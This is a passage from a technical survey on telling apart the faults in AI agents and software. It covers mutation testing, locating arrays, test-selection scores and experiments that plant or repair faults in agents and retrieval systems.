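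The developer needs another observation to tell the two cases apart. A log of tool calls would contain a save call in only one of them. The developer could also add an intermediate check, such as whether the harness received a request to write the file.

Recording which outputs were wrong separated Zhang's f3 and f4 in the same way. Shin and colleagues explain that testers can choose what counts as a program's "behaviour" in a test, including internal variables, running time or memory use. Mutation testers, who plant small faults in programs, already make this choice. *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding Mutation-Based Testing Methods* (2016) distinguishes "weak" mutation analysis, which compares a program's internal states, from "strong" mutation analysis, which compares only its external results.

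An extra observation can also make another test unnecessary. After running Test 2 in the missing-report example, the developer can look for the file by hand without running the script again. There are now three possible results: the grader passes the run (P or Q), the grader fails it but the file exists (S), or there is no file (R). One run now provides 1.5 bits of information instead of 1.

However, an intermediate check can wrongly flag a working agent, for example if the agent saves the report by a route the check doesn't cover. Such checks are safer for explaining a failure than for deciding whether the agent passed.

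Some faults are not worth separating because the same repair fixes them. For example, if either of two lines in a configuration file could have made the folder read-only, and the developer would replace the whole file anyway, the diagnosis doesn't need to identify which line was responsible.

### Requiring a different signature for every fault

Software testers can use mutation testing to design a suite that tells faults apart. They make many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small artificial change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. A test kills a mutant if the mutant behaves differently from the original program on that test. The traditional standard requires a suite to kill every mutant, which amounts to complete fault coverage with the mutants as the fault list.

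Shin and colleagues propose a stricter standard, distinguishing mutation adequacy. It requires every mutant to have a different pattern of kills from the original and from every other mutant. In their example, a 1 means that the test kills the mutant:

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| m1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| m2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| m3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| m4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

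Test 1 kills all four mutants, so it meets the traditional standard, but it doesn't separate any of them from each other. The new score is the number of different rows divided by the number of programs, including the original. It is 2/5 with Test 1 alone, 3/5 with Tests 1 and 2, and 5/5 with all three. Unlike diagnostic resolution, this score can't fall when a suite gains a test.

The researchers applied the standard to 352 of the real bugs in Defects4J. The tests that developers had written for these projects killed 242,437 mutants but produced only 60,043 distinct patterns, a resolution of about 0.25. Resolution was 0.09 for Commons Lang, a library with an average of 176 relevant tests per bug, and 0.42 for the Closure compiler, which had about 3,300. More tests probably help, but some mutants are likely to be equivalent to each other.

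For each bug, the researchers built as many as 1,000 test suites to meet each standard, drawing tests at random from the developers' collection and keeping those that raised the score. Suites that fully met the stricter standard detected the real bug 94.3% of the time on average, compared with 87.7% for the traditional standard, but the stricter suites also had 1.56 times as many tests. When the researchers combined traditional suites to reach the same size, detection rose to 90.2%, so size accounts for over a third of the gain. According to the abstract, the stricter standard detects 1.33 times more faults. That figure is an average of each bug's ratio, one of which is above 14.

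These results suggest that tests chosen to separate known faults can also help catch bugs that were not on the fault list. They don't show whether developers could find the cause faster, or that such tests should run first. *Empirical Evaluation of Mutation-based Test Case Prioritization Techniques* (Shin, Yoo and colleagues, 2017) compared ordering tests by how many additional mutants each one separated with ordering them by how many additional mutants each one killed. Across the same 352 bugs, neither approach was consistently better at finding the bug early.

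Most of the time goes into filling in the table of which tests kill which mutants. In one case with 6,956 tests and 1,924 mutants, this took 6,307 seconds, while choosing a suite took 0.186 seconds. The stricter standard requires the result of every test on every mutant, whereas under the traditional standard, testing can stop on a mutant after the first kill.

The same idea can help someone choose which faults to plant. *Effectively Sampling Higher Order Mutants Using Causal Effect* (2021) divides the number of distinct kill patterns by the number of mutants to measure how diverse a set of mutants is. A low value means many planted faults make the same tests fail, so they add little to an experiment on diagnosis.

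### Faults that depend on a combination of settings

Some failures occur only when two settings are combined. An agent might work with either a new model or a long prompt, but fail with both. Testers often look for such faults with a covering array, a set of tests in which every combination of a chosen number of settings appears at least once. *Constrained locating arrays for combinatorial interaction testing* (2018) cites evidence that combinations of two or three settings are enough to reveal most faults. But Seidel, Sarkar and colleagues point out in *Separating interaction effects using locating and detecting arrays* that a covering array generally doesn't identify the combination responsible.

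Suppose an agent has three settings: an old or new model, a short or long prompt, and memory off or on. There are 12 possible pairs of settings, and four tests can cover them all:

| Model | Prompt | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| old | short | off |
| old | long | on |
| new | short | on |
| new | long | off |

If only the last test fails, the cause could be the new model with the long prompt, the new model without memory, or the long prompt without memory. Each of these pairs appears only in that test.

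A locating array is a set of tests in which each possible combination appears in a different set of tests, so the pattern of failures identifies the faulty one. Six tests are enough here:

| Test | Model | Prompt | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | old | short | on |
| 2 | old | long | off |
| 3 | old | long | on |
| 4 | new | short | off |
| 5 | new | short | on |
| 6 | new | long | off |

If the new model fails with the long prompt, only Test 6 fails. If the new model fails without memory, Tests 4 and 6 fail. If the long prompt fails without memory, Tests 2 and 6 fail. Each of the other nine pairs and each single setting also has its own pattern of failed tests.

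This diagnosis assumes that only one combination is faulty. When Tests 4 and 6 fail, the developer blames the new model without memory, but the new model might also fail with the long prompt. That pair appears only in Test 6, which fails anyway, so the developer can't tell whether it is faulty. A detecting array avoids this doubt by including every pair that isn't faulty in at least one test that passes. For these three settings, and with at most one faulty pair, that takes all eight possible tests. *Detecting arrays for effects of multiple interacting factors* (Colbourn and Syrotiuk, 2024) studies how to build such arrays for larger systems.

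The savings grow with the number of settings. Ten two-valued settings allow 1,024 configurations but only 180 pairs of setting values. By the counting rule, eight pass/fail tests could in principle give each pair a different pattern of results, though a real array would need more. The developer has to know all the relevant settings in advance, and the simple versions assume that a faulty combination always causes a failure.

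Real systems also forbid some combinations. *Constrained locating arrays* extends the method to such systems and reports that its algorithm can handle problems of practical size. But a constraint can make two causes impossible to tell apart. If only the new model supports memory, every test with memory on also uses the new model, so no permitted test can show whether the fault lies in memory alone or in the combination of memory and the new model.

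### Choosing tests by entropy or with a learned score

Entropy-based selection can also handle components that fail only some of the time. In the three-component example from Perez and colleagues, c1 had to be faulty, along with c2 or c3. They calculate an 83% chance that the second fault is in c2 and a 17% chance that it is in c3, which leaves 0.66 bits of uncertainty. They estimate that c2, if faulty, behaves normally in 19% of tests, and that c3, if faulty, does so in 50%. A test that runs only c2 would therefore reduce this uncertainty by 0.33 bits on average, and a test that runs only c3 would reduce it by 0.25, so the developer would test c2 next and then recalculate the probabilities.

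This method needs a probability for every possible explanation, and the number of explanations grows rapidly when faults can combine. Many software tools therefore use simpler scores based on which parts of the program each test runs, such as DDU, density alone or the number of ambiguity groups.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Learning a Precise Measurement for Fault Diagnosis Capability of Test Cases*, trained a small neural network to score tests instead. The network receives four numbers. Two describe the current suite: how many tests it has and how many ambiguity groups it leaves. The other two describe the candidate test:

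- "Cover" measures how closely the parts of the program it runs match those run by the failing test. If the candidate passes, it makes all the shared parts less suspicious.
- "Split" measures how well it divides ambiguity groups. It gives more weight to large groups and to even splits.

During training, the network chooses tests one at a time and receives a reward based on how far the faulty part has risen in the list of suspects.

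For each of 351 Defects4J bugs, the researchers started with one failing test and used each selection technique to add ten developer-written tests. They then counted the bugs for which a faulty method (a named block of code) ranked first or in the top ten.

| How to choose the added tests | Ranked first | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| No added tests | 4 | 65 |
| Density only | 12 | 101 |
| DDU | 17 | 127 |
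| Number of ambiguity groups | 39 | 149 |
| Learned score | 50 | 203 |
| FDG, which uses the results so far | 68 | 222 |
| All available tests | 110 | 277 |

One of their examples shows how counting groups can lead to poor test choices. A failing test ran six methods, all equally suspicious at first. Ten tests chosen by counting groups left the faulty method tied for third place, because many of the groups they split were in methods without a bug. Tests chosen with the learned score separated the methods likely to be faulty, and the faulty method ranked first after four tests. Entropy-based selection would also avoid this mistake if its probabilities were reasonable, since splitting an unlikely group barely reduces the entropy.

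The learned score seems to work well more because of the two test features than because of the learning. Zhao and colleagues also tried adding "cover" and "split" with fixed weights. The best of five weightings put a faulty method in the top ten for 202 bugs, compared with 203 for the trained network. The network's advantage also shrank when the candidates came from the test generator EvoSuite. It then put a faulty method first for 34 bugs, compared with 33 each for DDU and group counting. Using every generated test put a faulty method first for only 37 bugs, so the candidates were the main limit.

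FDG is the only adaptive method in the table, since it uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next one. It did better than the learned score, which fits the theory, but the two did not differ statistically significantly in overall ranking accuracy. The methods also use different formulas, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of adapting.

Adapting also has a practical drawback. A person has to supply the correct answer to each generated test before anyone can tell whether the program passed. FDG needs that answer after every choice, while the other scores can choose all ten tests first. New tasks for AI agents also need graders, and Huang and colleagues found many faulty graders in their ProbeAgent drafts. A developer who adds a test to settle a diagnosis should therefore first check that a correct reference solution passes it.

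## Experiments with planted faults

Researchers can apply mutation testing to AI agents as well as to ordinary programs. They run the evaluation suite on the unmodified agent as a control, make one small change such as deleting a tool, confirm that the change took effect, and run the suite again. Because an agent's results also vary by chance, researchers need a rule for how large a difference between the two runs counts.

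An experiment with planted faults can measure detection, which is whether the results changed, or identification, which is whether someone who saw only the results could tell which fault was present. To measure identification, researchers need the result of every test under every fault, so that they can compare the pattern of results each fault produces. Ideally, a person or program would also diagnose the fault without knowing the answer. Most of the experiments so far measure only detection.

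### How a pass rate can hide a broken tool

Yadav planted seven faults in the airline agent, including the three described earlier, and ran two suites on each version. One suite was the 50 hand-written tasks. The other had 90 scenarios that a language model generated from the airline's policy, three for each of 30 requirements. A fault counted as detected if the pass rate fell by more than 10 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval for the fall excluded zero. This is a stricter standard than fault coverage, which needs only one failed test.

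The generated suite detected one of the seven faults and the hand-written suite detected none. The table shows how many points the pass rate fell; a negative number means it rose. The "most possible" columns are explained below.

| Planted fault | Hand-written: most possible | Hand-written: actual fall | Generated: most possible | Generated: actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour clause deleted | 4 | −6 | 0 | 4 |
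| One policy condition inverted | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Cancellation tool removed | 6 | −4 | 9 | 8 |
| Tool parameter renamed | – | 12 | – | 10 |
| Every customer transferred | 10 | −2 | 10 | 14 (detected) |
| Policy cut to its first 40% | – | 14 | 49 | 2 |
| History cut to the last four turns | – | −8 | – | −4 |

The two falls of more than 10 points in the hand-written suite don't count as detections because their intervals include zero. With one run per task, these intervals extended about 15 points on either side.

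Yadav shows that most of the faults had little chance of being detected in this way. Suppose a suite has N tasks. A fault affects only some of them, and the unmodified agent passes b of those. It also passes q tasks that the fault doesn't affect. The pass rate before the fault is (b + q)/N. At worst, the fault makes all b tasks fail, which leaves a pass rate of q/N. The largest possible fall is therefore:

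(b + q)/N − q/N = b/N

A developer can calculate this ceiling before anything goes wrong, using only the unmodified agent's results and a list of the tasks that involve each tool or clause. Yadav could list the affected tasks for five of the seven faults. For four of those five, the ceiling was 10 points or less in every suite that contained any of the listed tasks. The 10-point threshold is a convention, but lowering it to 5 points would have added only one detection, the renamed parameter in the generated suite.

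The formula also shows why a bigger suite can make a fault harder to see. If b is 3, the ceiling is 6 points in a suite of 50 tasks and 0.6 points in a suite of 500, unless some of the added tasks also involve the fault.

Seven of the 50 hand-written tasks involve the cancellation tool. The unmodified agent passed three of them, and the agent without the tool failed all seven. Its total still rose from 25 to 27, because it passed five more of the other 43 tasks. The same thing happened when Yadav removed a retail agent's tool for exchanging items. The agent then failed all six exchange tasks it had previously passed, but its total rose from 20 to 21 out of 48.

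Scoring only the affected tasks makes the damage visible. On those tasks, the pass rate fell by 43 points in the hand-written airline suite and the retail suite, and by 67 in the generated airline suite. However, small groups of tasks give noisy results. When Yadav reran the seven airline tasks, the agent without the tool passed none of 21 runs and the unmodified agent passed only three, a fall of 14 points instead of 43. At that rate, the unmodified agent would pass about one of the seven tasks per run, so the ceiling for the whole suite would be about 2 points instead of 6.

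The ceiling is too low when a fault affects tasks that nobody listed. None of the 48 hand-written retail tasks mentions a transfer to a human, so the ceiling for the fault that transfers every customer was zero. The pass rate still fell by 17 points, because an agent can transfer a customer in any conversation. In the hand-written airline tasks, the share of conversations with a transfer rose from 36% to 84%.

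The measured drop for this fault also depended on the type of grader. In the generated airline suite, the pass rate fell by 7 points when graded by a check of the final database and by 22 points when graded by a language model that read the conversation. In retail, the drops were 0 and 20 points. Even a fault that could lower the pass rate a lot may go undetected. Cutting the policy to its first 40% affected 51 of the 90 generated scenarios and could have lowered the pass rate by 49 points, but the actual drop was only 2 points.

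Yadav's experiment measures detection. The scores for affected tasks don't diagnose the fault, because Yadav chose those tasks knowing which fault he had planted. A developer who didn't know would have to score the tasks for every tool and clause, and some of those scores would move by chance. Yadav also proposes grouping conversations by what the agent did, such as whether it transferred the customer, but hasn't tested this. This could help identify causes, since a jump in transfers from 36% to 84% would lead a developer to the transfer instruction much faster than a 14-point fall in the pass rate would.

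A fuller experiment need not be expensive, at least with a small model. Yadav's 1,120 airline conversations cost $3.17 to run and grade. At that price, 10,000 runs would cost about $28, enough to test each of 20 faults on each of 50 tasks ten times.

### Handoffs and permissions between agents

Many systems divide their work among several agents. One example in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) is an airline service with three agents. The first receives every customer and hands them to either an agent that answers common questions or an agent that changes seats. Each of those two agents has one tool, and the software blocks it from using the other's.

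Kahani and Bagherzadeh planted faults in ten such systems, all built with OpenAI's Agents SDK and run on GPT-4.1 mini. They defined 14 kinds of small change, including removing a handoff, swapping two agents' instructions, making a tool return errors and lifting a restriction. This gave 1,084 mutants. They ran each test three times on the original system and three times on the mutant, and counted a change if at least two of the mutant's runs differed from the original's usual behaviour. They used three criteria:

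- Coordination: the agents used different tools, made different handoffs or ran into different restrictions.
- Outcome: the system completed a request it had previously refused, or the reverse, or it took different steps.
- Safety: an agent succeeded in using a tool that the original system forbade.

The study compared four suites. The smoke test suite covers agents within two handoffs of the start, and the random suite contains 10% of all possible tests. For each agent, the task-success suite has one test that reaches the agent and, if the agent has tools, one that uses a tool. The reference suite has a test for every agent, handoff, permitted tool and restriction.

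| Suite | Coordination | Outcome | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke test | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.559 |
| Random | 0.488 | 0.506 | 0.401 |
| Task success | 0.560 | 0.563 | 0.503 |
| Reference | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The reference suite's perfect scores follow from how Kahani and Bagherzadeh calculated them. For each mutant, they ran every test that involves the changed part, and they excluded the mutant if none of those tests detected it. The reference suite contains all of those tests, so it necessarily detects every remaining mutant, which is why they present it as an upper bound.

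Leaving out undetected mutants is reasonable when they don't change behaviour, but it also removes real faults that the tests were too weak to reveal. For coordination, 983 of the 1,084 mutants remained. If all 1,084 counted, the reference suite would score 0.91 and the smoke test about 0.65. The suites also differ in size. On the airline example, the reference suite has 13 tests, the task-success suite has five and the random suite has about one, so part of the gap in scores comes from running more tests.

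The safety scores are low because most tests give an agent no reason to do what it shouldn't. If a developer accidentally lets the question-answering agent change seats, it still answers ordinary questions correctly, and a test reveals the fault only if the agent tries to change a seat. The reference suite asks each agent to take forbidden actions. The other three suites had the most difficulty with faults that remove a restriction without explicitly granting permission, and detected 19% to 28% of these mutants by the outcome criterion.

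The experiment measures whether tests detect the mutants, and Kahani and Bagherzadeh don't report which mutants share a signature. A fault-by-test matrix built from their data would also have gaps, because they ran each mutant only on the tests that involve the changed part. In the airline example, suppose one mutant removes the handoff to the question-answering agent and another removes the agent itself. Either way, no customer can reach the agent, so the two mutants would probably give the same results on all 13 tests. The reference suite would then detect both mutants without showing whether to restore the handoff or the agent.

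Using several criteria narrows the search. Only two of the 14 kinds of fault, lifting a restriction and redirecting an agent to the wrong tool, led to a successful forbidden call. A developer who sees such a call could therefore rule out the other 12, provided the cause is one of the 14. If a tool starts returning errors, the agents may still call the same tools but fail to complete the request. The fault then affects the result on the outcome criterion but not on the coordination criterion.

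### Predicting which tests will expose a fault

Predicting which faults a test will expose just by reading it would save a lot of work. In *REGATTA*, Luong and Sanyal (2026) compared such predictions with the results of running the tests. They used three language models to write 180 suites of 30 scenarios each for agents in banking, insurance, healthcare and financial technology. They also wrote 25 faults, five for each of five combinations of industry and country. In one fault, the agent is instructed to report transactions above $15,000, although the rule sets the threshold at $10,000.

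A language model read each scenario and predicted whether it would expose a given fault. Luong and Sanyal then ran the scenarios on an agent with the faults in its instructions, and a language model judged whether the reply showed the fault. For each pair of a suite and a fault, they recorded whether at least one of the suite's scenarios exposed the fault. The predicted and observed results disagreed for 31% to 34% of pairs, depending on which model wrote the suite.

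The table shows the share of faults detected by suites that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote.

| Type of fault | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | 75% | 63% |
| Missing regulation | 87% | 95% |
| Acting outside its role | 45% | 32% |
| Weakness to manipulation | 67% | 20% |
| Wrong calculation | 20% | 38% |

Many scenarios seemed likely to expose a weakness to manipulation but didn't when the agent ran. Calculation faults, however, were exposed even by scenarios that seemed unlikely to reveal them, because the agent also made the wrong calculations in replies to unrelated requests.

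Chance variation doesn't seem to explain most of the disagreement. Luong and Sanyal repeated the experiment for US insurance with a newer model and ran the agent twice. The two runs agreed for 92% of pairs, but predictions agreed with observations for only 54%, slightly below the 55% expected by chance given how often each method reported a detection.

These results show the risk of choosing a distinguishing test by prediction alone. A financial expert who reviewed 50 of the predictions disagreed with seven. In all seven, the model had predicted that the test would expose the fault, and the expert thought it wouldn't. Usually, the scenario was about the right topic, but agents with and without the fault could have behaved the same way.

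The results don't identify causes, because Luong and Sanyal planted all five faults for an industry and country in the same agent and didn't run an unmodified agent for comparison. If an agent doesn't report a $12,000 transaction, the planted threshold could be responsible, but so could another planted fault, or the agent might have made the same mistake without any. Two faults could also hide each other's effects. The judge answered a separate question about each fault, but its answers show only whether a reply was consistent with that fault. Running six versions of each agent, one unmodified and five with a single fault each, would have made the causes much clearer.

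An audit after the runs also found that seven of the 25 planted faults misstated the legal rule they were meant to break. Experimenters know what they changed in an agent, but they can still be wrong about what the agent should have done.

In *AdaT²*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a language model talk to an agent, work out the rules it follows and write tests for requests that those rules allow or forbid. To evaluate this method, they made eight faulty versions each of an airline agent and a retail agent, rewriting one passage of the policy in each version, and used the original agents as controls. The tests detected all eight airline faults and four of the eight retail faults. An earlier method, AgentEval, produced less than a third as many tests and detected five of the airline faults and two of the retail faults.

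These results differ greatly from Yadav's partly because the researchers defined detection differently. Lin and colleagues counted a fault as detected if at least one test passed on the original agent and failed on the faulty one, and a language model acting as auditor attributed the failure to the planted fault. Yadav counted a fault as detected only if the average over the whole suite fell. Under a single-test rule, the missing cancellation tool would probably have counted as detected, since three tasks went from pass to fail. Lin and colleagues also ran only tests that covered the rewritten passage.

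The auditor's role brings this experiment closer to a test of identification, but the auditor received a description of the fault before deciding whether it explained the failure. Confirming a suggested cause is easier than picking the right one from a list, and much easier than finding it without a list.

### Faults that tests never trigger or never reveal

A test can miss a fault because it never triggers the fault, or because it doesn't check anything the fault changed. In *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, Xu and Tao (2026) distinguished these cases by comparing the internal state of a faulty program with that of a correct one after every step.

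The software studied displays an agent's conversations. It receives messages, status updates and occasional snapshots of the whole conversation. These can arrive twice or in the wrong order, and the software has to combine them into one correct display. It contains no language model and is deterministic, so the results don't vary between runs.

Xu and Tao began with 11 checks, and the correct program passed them all. A version with every planned defect failed eight, and one check couldn't run on it. This is the usual evidence that a suite works. But when they removed only the code that discards duplicate events, the program still passed all 11 checks, including two meant to test duplicates. The duplicates in those two checks carried sequence numbers, so a separate protection against old events rejected them. Even if accepted, they would have changed nothing, because they rewrote a message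 with identical content. Xu and Tao added a twelfth check with a duplicate that neither of these could mask.

They then froze the suite and asked for ten new faults from a reader who knew the titles of the checks but hadn't seen their inputs. The suite detected five. Its checks never triggered three of the others. For example, one fault made the program treat session names that differ only in capitalization as the same, and no check used two such names. The remaining two faults changed the program's internal state in ways that no check could reveal.

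A stricter check on the same inputs can't reveal a fault that those inputs never trigger. For the two hidden faults, Xu and Tao could have inspected more of the internal state, but they chose to add new inputs for all five missed faults. They listed seven ways in which inputs could differ, such as whether a duplicate arrives immediately or after another event. The existing checks covered two of the seven. For each of the other five, they predicted which missed fault a new input would expose, then added that input and kept the same kinds of pass/fail conditions.

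All five predictions were correct, and the enlarged suite detected all ten faults. The table shows which checks failed for each.

| Planted fault | Original 12 checks | All 17 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Finds duplicates by message instead of event | C-08 | C-08 |
| 2. Removes duplicates only for messages | none | C-13 |
| 3. Remembers only one event when looking for duplicates | none | C-13, C-14 |
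| 4. Snapshot resets the position in the event stream | C-09 | C-09 |
| 5. Merges messages with the same sender and text | C-03 | C-03 |
| 6. Ignores capital letters in session names | none | C-15 |
| 7. Miscounts by one when looking for missing events | C-05, C-06 | C-05, C-06 |
| 8. Lets an equally old update undo a finished status | none | C-16 |
| 9. Snapshot drops messages that arrived live | C-09 | C-09 |
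| 10. Acknowledgement overwrites a fuller status | none | C-17 |

Xu and Tao set out to measure detection, but their list of failed checks can also be used to calculate diagnostic resolution. The original suite had coverage of 5/10 and resolution of 4/5, because faults 4 and 9 both caused only C-09 to fail. With the added inputs, coverage rose to 10/10 and resolution to 9/10. Each new input exposed a fault that the original suite had missed, and the newly detected faults all had different signatures.

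Faults 4 and 9 still need a test that tells them apart. It could send a live message, then a snapshot, and stop there. Fault 9 should make the message disappear immediately, while fault 4 should cause a visible problem only when another event arrives.

Xu and Tao acknowledge that the perfect coverage score is weak evidence of how the 17 checks would do on new faults, because they designed the new inputs after studying the five faults that the suite had missed. The original score of 5/10 is also not an estimate of how many natural faults the suite would catch, because the reader chose faults that were meant to get past it.

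### Does the failed check point to the faulty part?

Developers often name tests after the part of the system they cover and assume that a failure points to that part. In Xu and Tao's study, five faults that they had written alongside the checks each caused failures only in the expected group. The assumption was less reliable for the faults from the outside reader. Fault 1, a mistake in handling duplicates, caused a failure only in a check on whether different update paths lead to the same display, so a developer who went by the check's name would have started in the wrong place.

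*Layer-Isolated Evaluation* (2026) measures this kind of diagnosis more directly. It tests the fixed software around the model in a production agent, without calling the model. The tests form 19 "slices", each covering one part of that software. The researchers planted seven faults, each in a single part, and ranked the slices by how far their results fell. If the slice for the faulty part ranks first, a developer who starts at the top of the list will look in the right place.

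This measures identification, although it finds the faulty part and not the exact fault. It also distinguishes two patterns: a fault in a self-contained part mainly affects one slice, while a fault in a part that others depend on affects many, with its own slice near the top of the ranking. The overall pass rate could be the same in both cases.

However, the researchers wrote each slice to check exactly what its part should do, so, as they point out, breaking the part almost inevitably breaks the slice. Checking that the other slices stay unaffected is a harder test, but its result can also depend on the test setup. If one test leaves data behind for the next, an unrelated slice can appear to fail because of the planted fault. The researchers also chose all seven types of fault themselves, and say that this small set can't show whether the method would locate faults that nobody had anticipated.

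### How closely planted faults resemble natural ones

Researchers usually try to plant realistic faults. Yadav based his seven on published studies of agent failures, including the catalogue by Cemri and colleagues, and Kahani and Bagherzadeh drew on agent code and bug reports. But a planted fault can belong to a realistic type and still be an unrealistic example of it. Yadav planted only one fault of each type in the airline agent, and deleting the 24-hour clause improved the results on the tasks it affected.

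In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) used both artificial and real faults. They studied ten popular open-source agents and focused on the harness code that handles the model's output. They first used standard tools to make small changes to this code. The agents' own tests detected 33.6% of these changes on average, ranging from 3.6% to 70.9%.

Xiong and colleagues then built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write more tests, and compared it with existing test generators. Its tests increased the share of artificial faults detected, and this increase was about 70% larger than the one from the best competitor for each agent. The difference was much larger for real bugs. Xiong and colleagues collected 250 bugs that developers had already fixed and told each generator which functions or classes to test. HarnessTester found 43 of the bugs, and the best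 existing generators found two.

The results on artificial faults therefore showed which method was better but gave little idea of how much better. The comparison isn't exact, because the generators worked under different conditions in the two experiments. Xiong and colleagues also kept only bugs that the agents' existing tests had missed, which were probably harder to find than average. Even so, finding 17% of the bugs after being told where to look is a modest result.

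One bug that HarnessTester found in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, suggests why real faults can be harder to detect than planted ones. The software removes passwords and other secrets before it saves a record of the agent's actions, but it missed secrets stored in a list inside another list. A test could run every line of this code and still pass. To catch the bug, it had to build a valid record of an action with a secret in such a list, then inspect the saved file. By contrast, many tests that run a line of code will fail if someone replaces a plus sign in it with a minus sign.

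The agents that researchers use as controls also have real faults. When Lin and colleagues ran their tests on the unmodified agents in four domains, 15 valid tests failed, and a human expert confirmed that the agent was at fault in 12 of them, nine of which were in retail. Planting a fault in such an agent gives it at least two faults, and the researcher knows about only one. Lin and colleagues reduced this problem by counting a detection only if the test had passed on the original agent.

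All the planted faults were in policies, instructions, tools, permissions or ordinary code, which are easy to edit one at a time. None were in the model itself, and none were wrong answer keys or broken graders, although these would be just as easy to create. A lack of ability in the model is harder to imitate. Replacing the model with a weaker one would change many abilities at once, and telling a capable model to do badly would change its disposition, not its ability. A real lack of ability might also raise the failure rate slightly on many tasks instead of breaking a few completely, which would make it much harder to recognise than a missing tool.

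## Experiments that vary or repeat a failed task

Researchers can also start from a failure that nobody planted. They state a suspected cause, change one thing, run the agent again and see whether it fails again. This lets them study causes inside the model, which are hard to plant. But nobody knows the true cause, so they have to infer it from how the results change.

The change can either remove the suspected cause or keep it and alter the rest of the task. In the missing-report example, a developer might suspect that the agent stops before saving its work. If that is right, repeating the task with a reminder to save should prevent the failure, and a different task that also ends with saving a file should reproduce it.

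The developer also needs to rerun the original task unchanged, because an agent that fails a task on 70% of runs will still succeed on 30% of them after a change that has no effect.

### Supplying the correct document

In a retrieval-augmented system, a retriever searches documents for passages relevant to a question, and a language model, the generator, writes an answer from them. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists three possible causes of a wrong answer: the retriever misses the right document, the software leaves the relevant passage out of the text it gives the generator, or the generator has the evidence and still answers wrongly.

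Component substitution helps locate failures in a system that retrieves passages before answering. The developer replaces the retriever's output with a passage that contains the answer. If the system now answers correctly, the problem arose before the generator. If the answer is still wrong, better search alone would not have fixed it.

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) analyses 2,588 failures that remained after this substitution, in four models with 360 million to 7 billion parameters. The most common failure at every size was an answer with no meaningful overlap with the passage, which accounted for 61% of the largest model's failures and all of the smallest model's. In another 24% of its failures, the largest model declined to answer although the passage contained the answer. Some of the remaining failures were partly due to the grader, which rejected answers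 that were right but in the wrong form. Accepting them would have raised the largest model's score on questions classed as unknown to it from 14.6% to about 21%.

Replacing a component's output with a correct one can mislead a developer when the system has two faults. Suppose the retriever misses the right document, and the generator would have misread it anyway. Supplying the document doesn't correct the answer, so the developer blames the generator and may never notice the retriever's fault.

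A rule in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) would give the opposite diagnosis. It uses two scores from the trace, one for whether the retrieved passages contained what the answer needed and one for whether they support the answer. If the needed evidence is missing, the rule attributes the failure to retrieval, whatever the other score is. Its diagnosis matched the planted cause for 91% of 600 simulated wrong answers, though real scores may be less reliable. A developer who used both methods would find both faults.

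The substitution also has to change only one thing. In *A Systems-Level Analysis*, retrieving more passages made it more likely that the right one was included, but answer quality peaked at a moderate number of passages and then fell. Extra passages add distracting text as well as evidence, so if a developer retrieves more of them and the answers don't improve, retrieval could still have been the problem.

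Sorting errors by inspection avoids the complications of these experiments but gives weaker evidence about causes. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) attributes 32.5% of 200 errors to retrieval and 31.0% to generation, but those shares don't show how many answers would have been right if the system had retrieved the correct document.

### Repairing one search among several

Some agents search several times and use each result to write the next query. A mistake in the first search can lead to a bad second query, and it is hard to tell which search to repair.

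Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, tested whether repairs can identify the search that caused a failure. They planted the faults, so they knew which search was at fault. In one experiment, they changed a single fact in the documents from one search, let the agent continue, and kept the runs that ended in a wrong answer. They then repaired one search at a time, starting with the earliest, by repeating its query on unaltered documents.

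In 51 failed runs, the fault was in the second search. When the researchers repaired a search and kept the results of all the others, they identified the faulty one in 59% of cases, compared with only 14% when they let the agent redo everything after the repair.

A likely reason for the low figure is that redoing the later steps changes too much. If the researchers apply the repair to the first search, which had no fault, the agent may word its second query differently, avoid the altered fact and answer correctly. The first search is then wrongly identified as the cause. Keeping the later results fixed creates a different problem, because they may include searches that the agent made only because of the fault. Some of the fault's effects then remain even after the faulty search is repaired.

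In another experiment, the planted faults were more visible, such as empty or irrelevant search results. Repairs made with the other results held fixed identified the faulty search in 51% of 43 failed runs when the fault was in the first search, 25% of 36 when it was in the second, and 48% of 21 when it was in the third. The researchers also gave the method the correct final answer, which a developer investigating a real failure might not have.

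In the experiment with altered facts, a language model that only read the trace identified the right search in 49% of cases, and the difference from 59% could be due to chance. Repairing a step is a more direct test than reading the trace, but Pothuru and colleagues didn't show that it is more accurate.

### Changing documents before and after retrieval

In *When Knowledge Changes*, Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026) started with questions that a retrieval-augmented system answered correctly and looked for changes that would make it fail. They used metamorphic testing, which checks how an answer changes when the input changes. For example, adding an irrelevant sentence to a document should not affect the answer, while adding a statement that contradicts the document should change the answer or make the system point out the conflict.

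The researchers made some changes before chunking, the step in which the software splits documents into short passages and indexes them. These changes can affect both what the retriever finds and what the generator does with it. The researchers made other changes to the retrieved passages before the generator received them. Any new error must then come from the generator, because the retriever has already finished.

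The experiment applied 11 kinds of change to five sets of questions, producing 28,500 changed versions. The system broke the expected relation in 4.9% to 10.2% of cases on average, depending on the questions and on which of two points the change was made at. Changes at the two points exposed mostly different faults. Of all the faults found at either point, only 12% to 45% appeared at both, and on four of the five sets the overlap was 18% or less.

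One question was what obstacle a runner had faced in her marathon training. The system correctly answered that she had sprained her ankle. When the researchers moved the boundaries between passages without changing any text, it answered that she had struggled to fit running around a full-time job. The retriever was set to return one passage, and moving the boundaries changed which passage it returned.

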